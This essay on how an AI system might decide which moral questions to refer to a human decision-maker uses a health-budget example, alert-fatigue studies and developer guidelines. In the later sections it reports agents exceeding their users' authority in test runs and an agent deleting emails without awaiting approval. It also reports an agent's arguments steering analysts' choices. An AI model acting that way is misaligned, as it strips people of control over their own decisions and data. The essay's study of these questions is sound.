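Old practices are a harder test for the signs of importance. Williams argues that most other societies have unknowingly been guilty of some moral catastrophe, and that his own probably is too. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and owned slaves. Williams thinks many people who did such things sincerely believed in them, and he sees no reason to suppose that the present generation is the first without serious blind spots.

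The table applies the five signs to Roman slavery, to the mosquitoes in the health budget, and to manipulation by advanced AI.

| Sign | Roman slavery | Killing mosquitoes | Manipulation by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Partly, since owners could free slaves but not give back lost years | The deaths are, but the policy is not | Probably, if people stop noticing it |
| Many affected | Yes, if slaves count | Only if insects count | Yes |
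| Repeated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New | No | No | Yes |
| Disputed by informed people | Hardly, unless one asks the slaves | Among philosophers, but probably not in most ministries | Yes, outside the obvious cases |

The signs work well for manipulation, which people already worry about, but badly for slavery. A Roman official who went through the list would have found that slavery affected many people and occurred every day, but the same was true of baking bread. To see the difference, he would have had to recognize that slavery did terrible harm to people who mattered, and his society had taught him not to see it that way.

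Disagreement might have helped if he had looked for it among slaves. They knew more about slavery than anyone else in Rome, and some risked their lives in revolts against it. Romans overlooked this sign of the question's importance because they did not consult slaves as informed people. A system can reduce the risk of a similar mistake by looking for objections from those who bear the burdens of a practice, even when the recognized experts all agree, but this doesn't help when those affected cannot object, as with mosquitoes.

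Williams's second argument is based on probability rather than history. Suppose that, for each of 15 independent matters such as prisons, abortion and world poverty, someone is 95 percent confident that society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that society is avoiding such a mistake on all 15 is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46 percent. A filter that dropped 15 questions with that much confidence in each would probably have dropped at least one that mattered. The calculation depends on independence, and errors about related matters such as pigs and mosquitoes may well occur together, which would make the risk smaller. Williams still thinks this estimate of the risk is conservative, because a full list would be much longer and many of the possible mistakes are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently.

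Some mistakes may concern issues that nobody has raised. As a strange example, Williams describes the possibility that each human brain contains two minds, one in each hemisphere, and that the dominant mind gives orders to the other. In the worst case, the United States would have 300 million slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody has tried to relieve. The number affected would make this one of the most important questions in the country, but a system can use that number as a sign of importance only after someone has thought of the possibility.

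Williams concludes that a society can't protect itself by guarding against possible catastrophes one by one. Guarding against one often makes another more likely or uses up the money needed to prevent it, and nobody can guard against a mistake they haven't imagined. He recommends investing in intellectual progress and staying flexible, for example by writing laws that expire unless legislators renew them. For the health ministry, this might mean preferring a one-year contract to a ten-year one, so that an official who later changes her mind about insects can act on it.

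Williams's example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to keep slave states from leaving the union. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have changed this. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. Recognising irreversibility here takes almost no moral judgement, because anyone who reads the text can see that it is meant to stop later generations from changing their minds. But this clearest form of the sign is narrow, because it doesn't cover the laws that upheld slavery for centuries, which the people in power could have repealed.

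### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

A few specialists can know a question well while the person making the decision is unaware of it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI system until it is solved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the system while it remains unsolved.

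Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm. When researchers solve such a problem, they remove a reason for delay, so leaders deploy the system sooner, leaving less time for the illegible problems. Making an illegible problem legible doesn't have this drawback, and Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem.

The same thing could happen with a health budget. Suppose the system sends the official the three questions she can easily grasp, about discounting, infants, and lives and years. She answers them, concludes that someone has checked the philosophy, and signs. If she had received no questions, she might have hesitated longer, and someone might have raised the question of insects.

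One commenter on Dai's post was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will react badly. That suspicion seems justified here, since an official who has answered three questions is usually better prepared to decide than one who has answered none. Dai also reports Paul Christiano's counterargument that people sometimes have to solve legible problems before less legible ones. An official who has thought about why an infant's death is bad may find it easier to think about a mosquito's. The system can reduce the risk of false confidence by telling her which kinds of questions it left out.

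Signs also have an advantage over the value of information when problems are illegible. With lives and years evenly balanced and one life set at 40 life-years, the official's answer was worth nothing if she was right no more than two thirds of the time. She will probably answer a question badly at first if she barely understands it, so a system that ranked questions by the expected value of her answer would tend to drop the illegible ones. A sign such as repetition doesn't depend on her ability, so it can bring a question to her attention even when she can't yet answer it.

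She would then need an explanation before she could give a useful answer, and a longer explanation gives the system more opportunities to steer her. In a later post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists many such problems and doubts that anyone can make all of them legible to the people who matter. One hope is that future AI advisers will understand them, but many are philosophical, so this depends on whether AI systems become good at philosophy. Dai regards that as a largely illegible problem too.

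## Setting the threshold and ending the assessment

The system now has a short list of questions about the health budget and at least a rough idea of how much each one matters. It still has to decide which to send. The usual rule in decision theory is to ask when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the downsides of asking. Those downsides are easy to underestimate, and working out either side of the comparison also takes time.

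### Gain against cost

Suppose, as before, that the system is evenly divided between counting life-years and counting lives, and treats one life as 40 life-years. If it doesn't ask, it will choose spraying. Asking delays whichever programme it chooses, and some people die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived. If the delay loses 500 life-years and the official is certain to answer correctly, her answer is worth 1,000, so the system should ask.

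Now suppose she is right only 75 percent of the time. If lives count equally, she will probably say so, and the system gains 2,000 life-years by switching to heart care. If years count, there is a one in four chance that she wrongly answers "lives" and the switch loses 4,000. The two cases are equally likely, so asking her gains an average of 750 life-years from the first and loses 500 from the second, a net gain of 250. The delay loses twice that, so the system should start spraying without asking.

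| How often the official is right | Worth of her answer | After subtracting the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | +500 |
| 90% | 700 | +200 |
| 83% | 500 | 0 |
| 75% | 250 | −250 |
| 67% | 0 | −500 |

The system breaks even when she is right five times in six. So whether to ask her depends on how reliable she is, and the system gets little feedback on that.

The delay is easier to change. A system that notices the question in January, for a budget due in June, can wait for an answer with almost no loss. While it waits, it can also do work that both programmes need, such as hiring nurses. If only 100 life-years were lost to the delay, an official who was right 75 percent of the time would be worth consulting.

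Repetition can also change the result. Suppose 50 districts face the same budget one after another, and an answer is worth 250 life-years in each. If only the first district has to wait, the answer is worth 12,500 life-years in total and the delay loses 500, so the system should ask. If all 50 wait, the delays lose 25,000 life-years, and the system should still not ask.

Adding a question can also make the official's answers to the others less reliable. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time when she receives three questions like this one, but 80 percent of the time when she receives ten. Each question delays a separate budget, and each delay loses the same 500 life-years. At 90 percent accuracy, each answer gains 700 life-years, so three questions produce a net gain of 600. At 80 percent, each answer gains only 400, so ten questions produce a net loss of 1,000, even though each would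 have passed the test alone. A developer therefore has to set the threshold for the whole set of questions a person will receive.

### When the official is entitled to be asked

The calculation treats the official only as a source of information. But if the decision is hers to make, as the choice to have an operation is the patient's, the system may be obliged to ask her even when her answer adds 250 life-years and the delay loses 500.

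The comparison with surgery is limited, though, because a patient who insists on time to think bears the risk of waiting, while the official's delay puts the infants and heart patients at risk. She holds her authority on their behalf, and she would be using it badly if she demanded to hear every question regardless of how the delay affected them.

She could set the threshold by telling the system that it may settle any question itself if waiting would mean losing more than 300 life-years, as long as it reports what it assumed. A system that follows this instruction still defers to her, since she chose the limit. If she has left no instruction and there is no time to ask, the system can choose the option that is easiest to reverse and tell her at once.

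When the purpose of deferring is to respect the official's authority, a better test for which questions to send her is whether she would object if she learned that the system had settled them without her. Expected gain is the wrong measure here too. A system could predict her objections well without any view about insects. But if she has never thought about insects, she will not object to anything the system assumes about them, so the test reproduces her blind spots. This would be a serious fault if the purpose were accuracy, but it is a smaller one here.

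### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have decades of experience with prescribing software that interrupts doctors too often. It warns them about allergies, drug interactions, and unsafe doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts.

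Overriding an alert can be appropriate. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Karen Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53 percent. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at almost the same rate, 77 and 78 percent. But when the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 percent of the kidney overrides.

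Most of the allergy alerts were noise that the hospital could have removed, while the kidney alerts were mostly right and doctors dismissed them anyway. A developer who looked only at how often people dismissed each kind of alert would treat the two alike. Similarly, if an official keeps dismissing questions about discounting, the questions may be trivial, or she may have stopped reading them.

The number of reminders seems to be part of the reason. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they were about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders also tend to involve sicker patients and busier doctors, so the number of reminders may not be the only cause.

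Browser warnings show a similar problem outside medicine. Digital Applied's blog post *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, in which people clicked through 70.2 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. In the same study, people clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently can take a warning seriously, but whether they do probably depends on its design and on how often earlier warnings were false.

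### How often AI agents ask

Much of the evidence about AI agents comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and runs software for its users. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of Anthropic's research by CFA UK, a professional body for investors. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the most common reason it stops, at 35 percent, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. These figures show that agents ask often on hard tasks, but they don't measure whether the questions were worth asking.

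Users respond by supervising less closely. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often. They may have learned where trouble usually starts and watch for it. Cautious people may also try the product and give it up, in which case the two groups would differ in temperament as well as experience.

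By default, Claude Code requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. As with the clinical alerts, the 93 percent could mean that the requests were mostly harmless or that nobody read them. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that sort actions by risk, so that users see fewer requests. The classifiers are a significance filter for actions, but they look for dangerous commands rather than philosophical assumptions.

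People's attention has become scarcer as agents have multiplied. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents spend more time waiting for people than working, but Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy is important to the business. That caution is useful for setting a threshold, because an agent's idle time matters much less than the person's attention and whatever goes wrong during the wait.

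### An answer that repeats the question

Even a person who reads every question may add less than the threshold rule assumes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts each worked with an AI agent to analyze data and recommend a policy. The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each. For each decision, a coin flip the analysts didn't know about set which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

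They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on that recommendation (17 percentage points), which was not statistically significant.

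The analysts' decisions in the trial, though not about moral philosophy, resembled embedded questions in one important way. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), there is often more than one reasonable answer, and the choice depends on the experience and values of whoever makes it.

The result can make a large difference to the value of asking. A rate of 86 percent would arise if analysts adopted the agent's option 72 percent of the time and decided for themselves the other 28 percent, agreeing with it by chance in half of those cases. Suppose the health official behaves the same way, is right 90 percent of the time when she decides for herself, and hears from a system that favours counting years. Her answer is then worth 28 percent of 700 life-years, or 196, well below the number lost to the delay. Asking would be worthwhile if the system put the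 question neutrally and she thought it through herself. Conditional answers may help, since they recommend neither view.

Agents also fail by not asking at all. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The article also describes how Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them. The agent had followed the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but it appears to have lost the instruction when it compressed her much larger real inbox to fit its working memory. A filter that exists only as an instruction could be lost the same way, most likely on the largest and most complicated decisions.

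### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both state a version of the threshold rule in words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent on a long task can waste a lot of time by stopping for human input. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as posing a question while it continues with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also asks Claude to take special care before a potentially destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude disagrees with a request, it can raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization, or decline.

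OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to a German trade report, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. In one example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill smaller gaps in its instructions itself while controlling side effects.

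The new version also gives reasons to ask that concern the user's judgement more than the action's risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should check when it expects a person might not endorse a request on reflection, or when a new opportunity has appeared that the person might want. It can point out overlooked consequences, but it should not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as their actual decision. If the health system predicted that the official would choose life-years after an afternoon's thought, OpenAI's guidance would let it suggest that the official take the afternoon to think, but would not let it act as though the official had already chosen.

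Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic focuses on the downsides of stopping and the moment before harm, while OpenAI lists more kinds of situations where a model should speak up. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character.

Neither approach helps much with embedded questions. All four questions in the health budget are unclear and sensitive, so OpenAI's criteria would support raising all of them. Under Anthropic's guidance, the system would pause before committing the money, but the guidance doesn't determine what it should ask about. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Model Spec examples have overdetermined answers, and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The bank details example has this fault, because almost everyone agrees that a changed account number deserves a phone call.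 An agent can also detect that change by comparing two numbers, but a comparison like that won't reveal that the ministry's figures leave out mosquitoes.

### The robot that was busy ignoring things

So far the system has compared questions as if doing so took no time or effort. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about what can happen when it does. A robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew that, but it hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

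Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot finishes proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot to tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb explodes again.

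Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version in 1969, the problem of stating in logic that an action leaves most things unchanged, without listing each one. Dennett and other philosophers broadened it to the question of how an agent can ignore nearly everything it knows without first examining it.

The third robot fails because it handles each irrelevant item separately, and a significance filter could easily do the same. A record of dropped questions is useful only if it is limited to the few that the system took seriously enough to test. If the system also recorded why it had not asked about the existence of numbers, the colour of the spraying equipment and thousands of similar matters, it would never finish the assessment and buy the insecticide.

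Modern language models rarely get stuck like this. They don't deduce consequences one by one, since training has shaped which considerations come up. But this has a drawback for deferral, because if the insects never come up, the system has no record of having dismissed them, and nobody who reads its notes will see that anything is missing.

### What another hour of thought is worth

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald propose a way to decide when to stop thinking. They treat a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice, minus the loss from the time it takes. A computation that cannot change the choice therefore has no value.

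Suppose the official is right 90 percent of the time, asking her loses 500 life-years, and the system assigns equal probability to a life being worth 20 life-years or 60. Her answer is worth 250 life-years at the lower rate and 1,150 at the higher one, an average of 700, so the system should ask, for an expected net gain of 200. If it could first work out the correct rate, it would ask only at the higher one. It would then gain 650 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 325. Working out the rate is therefore worth 125 life-years, the difference between 325 and 200, and the system should do it only if doing so loses fewer life-years than that.

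If the official were never wrong, the same work would be worth nothing. Her answer would be worth 500 at the lower rate and 1,500 at the higher one. Both are at least as much as the loss from the delay, so the system could ask without knowing the rate. A system can sometimes leave a hard philosophical question unresolved because the answer would not change its decision about whether to send a question.

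Russell and Wefald knew that an agent could spend more time on such estimates than it saved, so they simplified the process. The agent considers one step of thought at a time, as if it had to act straight afterwards, and uses statistics from similar problems to predict how far the step will change its estimates. Both shortcuts make sense for game-playing programs, one of their applications, but work less well for a health budget. Looking one step ahead misses pairs of questions that matter only together, such as discounting and the weight of an infant's lost years. A program can also play thousands of games and count how often a deeper search led to a better move, but no similar count exists for moral questions.

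Somebody could still object that the system needs to decide whether to make the estimate, then whether to spend time on *that* decision, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991) models an agent who is unsure which option is best, how to work that out, how to choose a way of working it out, and so on without end. It shows that, under certain conditions, a model can include all of these levels at once, so that a further level would add nothing new. This answers the charge that deciding well with limited reasoning is an incoherent idea. It helps a developer much less, because a model with infinitely many levels is not a procedure that a machine can run on a limited budget.

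Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* comes closer to a practical test. His regress concerns rules rather than effort, and it starts when someone doubts her rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Russell, who wrote about Rita's gamble, denied that such a person needs a further rule. Sepielli thinks people need some rule they can follow, though he admits they may sometimes have to take an unguided "leap of faith". But he argues that the rules' recommendations are likely to converge as people move up to higher-level rules. Even if the recommendations never converge on one action, they may narrow the options to a short list.

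A system could stop once its ranking methods agree on the questions the official has time for. Suppose it ranks the four questions with several methods, and each puts lives and years first but they disagree about second place. If the official has time for one question, the system needn't find out which method is best. But methods can agree because they share an error. If all of them start from the same low estimate of how much a mosquito's death matters, they will all put the insects last.

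Sepielli also points out that the same regress arises outside morality. Anyone who uses a rule to make decisions under factual risk, such as whether to pay for a device to deflect an asteroid, may doubt that rule too. This weakens the regress as an objection to deferral. A family doctor deciding whether to call a heart specialist could also question how long to spend on that decision, but doctors still make referrals.

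### Rules for stopping

The simplest way to end the assessment is to set a fixed limit. The ministry could give the system ten minutes of computing for each decision and allow it three questions a month. Enforcing this requires no philosophy, and it protects the official's attention. But a fixed limit ignores the stakes. A system that has used its three questions on office leases by the tenth of the month has none left for the malaria programme. The ministry can reduce the problem by setting higher limits for larger decisions and by letting the system exceed a limit if it explains why, though the limits will soon have little effect if explanations are easy to write.

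The people in charge can also set categories in advance. The official might require the system to ask before it wipes out a species and forbid it to ask about the discount rate, which the treasury sets. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives a good general reason for this approach. A model could in theory derive many answers from higher principles, but doing so on the fly is impractical and makes the model less predictable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of letting it grow with the agent's abilities. Categories also suit deferral as a matter of right, because an official who writes them has chosen which questions to decide.

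One such category is actions that cannot be undone, and Digital Applied recommends that coding agents ask before taking them. That works for deleting a database, but almost every health programme has permanent effects, so the official would have to name the ones she cares about. She would then be doing the philosophical work meant for the filter, though only once and without a deadline. Her categories will also miss anything she hasn't thought of.

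Learned habits can cover cases that written categories don't describe. Experienced doctors have seen enough patients to feel uneasy at the right moments, without calculating whether a symptom deserves a scan. The experienced Claude Code users who approve more and interrupt more may have a similar sense. A developer can try to give a system such habits by training it on examples of good and bad questions.

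The problem is the training signal. If developers reward a system for asking questions that change the user's mind, but users approve 93 percent of requests without much thought, the system will learn that most questions are pointless. It may also learn to ask questions that are easy to answer, or to phrase them so that people find them interesting. Experience doesn't correct a system's habits of judging how much a mosquito matters, so those habits will mostly reflect the opinions of the people who wrote the examples.

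A sensible design would probably use categories for the few matters the official never wants to leave to the system, a budget to protect her time, and habits to rank the rest. The habits need the most checking because most cases depend on them and nobody has written them down.

### Auditing the decisions that raised no question

An official can easily tell when a system refers too many questions to her, because she receives them. She doesn't see the questions it should have referred but didn't, so auditors need to have people examine a sample of the decisions in which it referred none.

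Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions in a year and raises a question in 400 of them. Auditors take a random sample of 100 from the 400, and reviewers find that 60 of the questions deserved the official's time. The auditors also take 200 of the other 9,600 decisions, and the reviewers find 6 in which the system should have asked. Scaling both samples up gives these estimates:

| | Deserved a question | Did not | Total |
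|---|---|---|---|
| System asked | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| System did not ask | 288 | 9,312 | 9,600 |
| Total | 528 | 9,472 | 10,000 |

Auditors who check only the questions the system asked will overrate it. Most of those questions were worthwhile, but the system caught only 240 of an estimated 528 worthwhile questions, or 45 percent. This estimate is very rough. With 6 misses in a sample of 200, the true number of misses could plausibly be from about 130 to 610, and the share caught from about 28 to 64 percent. Even if the reviewers had found no misses in the sample, there could still have been about 140 in the year. Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling heavily among large, irreversible or often repeated decisions and then adjusting the totals to account for this.

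Even when the system misses many deserved questions, lowering the threshold can do more harm than good. Suppose each deserved question gains 1,000 life-years, and asking any question loses 500. The questions the system now asks gain 600 on average, which is more than they lose. If a lower threshold added 300 questions and only 100 of them were deserved, the new questions would gain only 333 on average, less than the 500 each one loses. The ministry would do better to improve how the system ranks questions.

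These figures depend on who judges the decisions. The auditors need reviewers with different outlooks, perhaps one who would maximize life-years, one who thinks every patient has an equal claim, and one who specializes in animal ethics. Suppose the 6 misses are the decisions to which at least two of the three objected. The auditors might count only 1 miss if they required all three to object, and 22 if they required only one. The estimate for the year would then range from 48 misses to 1,056. They should report the whole range. If nearly all the extra objections came from the specialist in animal ethics, the ministry would also learn which outlook the filter neglects, which a single average would hide.

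The reviewers shouldn't know whether the system asked a question, and they should see the original budget before the system's summary of it. The analysts in the randomized trial followed a coin flip because an agent argued for it well, and reviewers who start from a system's summary could be swayed just as easily. Auditors can also plant test cases, such as a budget whose software contains a discount rate of 8 percent, and check whether the system notices. Because the auditors know what a planted case contains, they can score it without a panel.

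Reviewers must use their own partial answers to judge which questions deserved attention, so an audit faces the same objection as deferral. But it lets people with opposing partial answers check the system's partial answers on a few hundred cases, with time to think. It will still miss whatever all the reviewers overlook, so the ministry should keep the sampled decisions and give them to new reviewers some years later. If the new panel finds many more misses in the same 200 budgets, the ministry can estimate how much the first panel overlooked.
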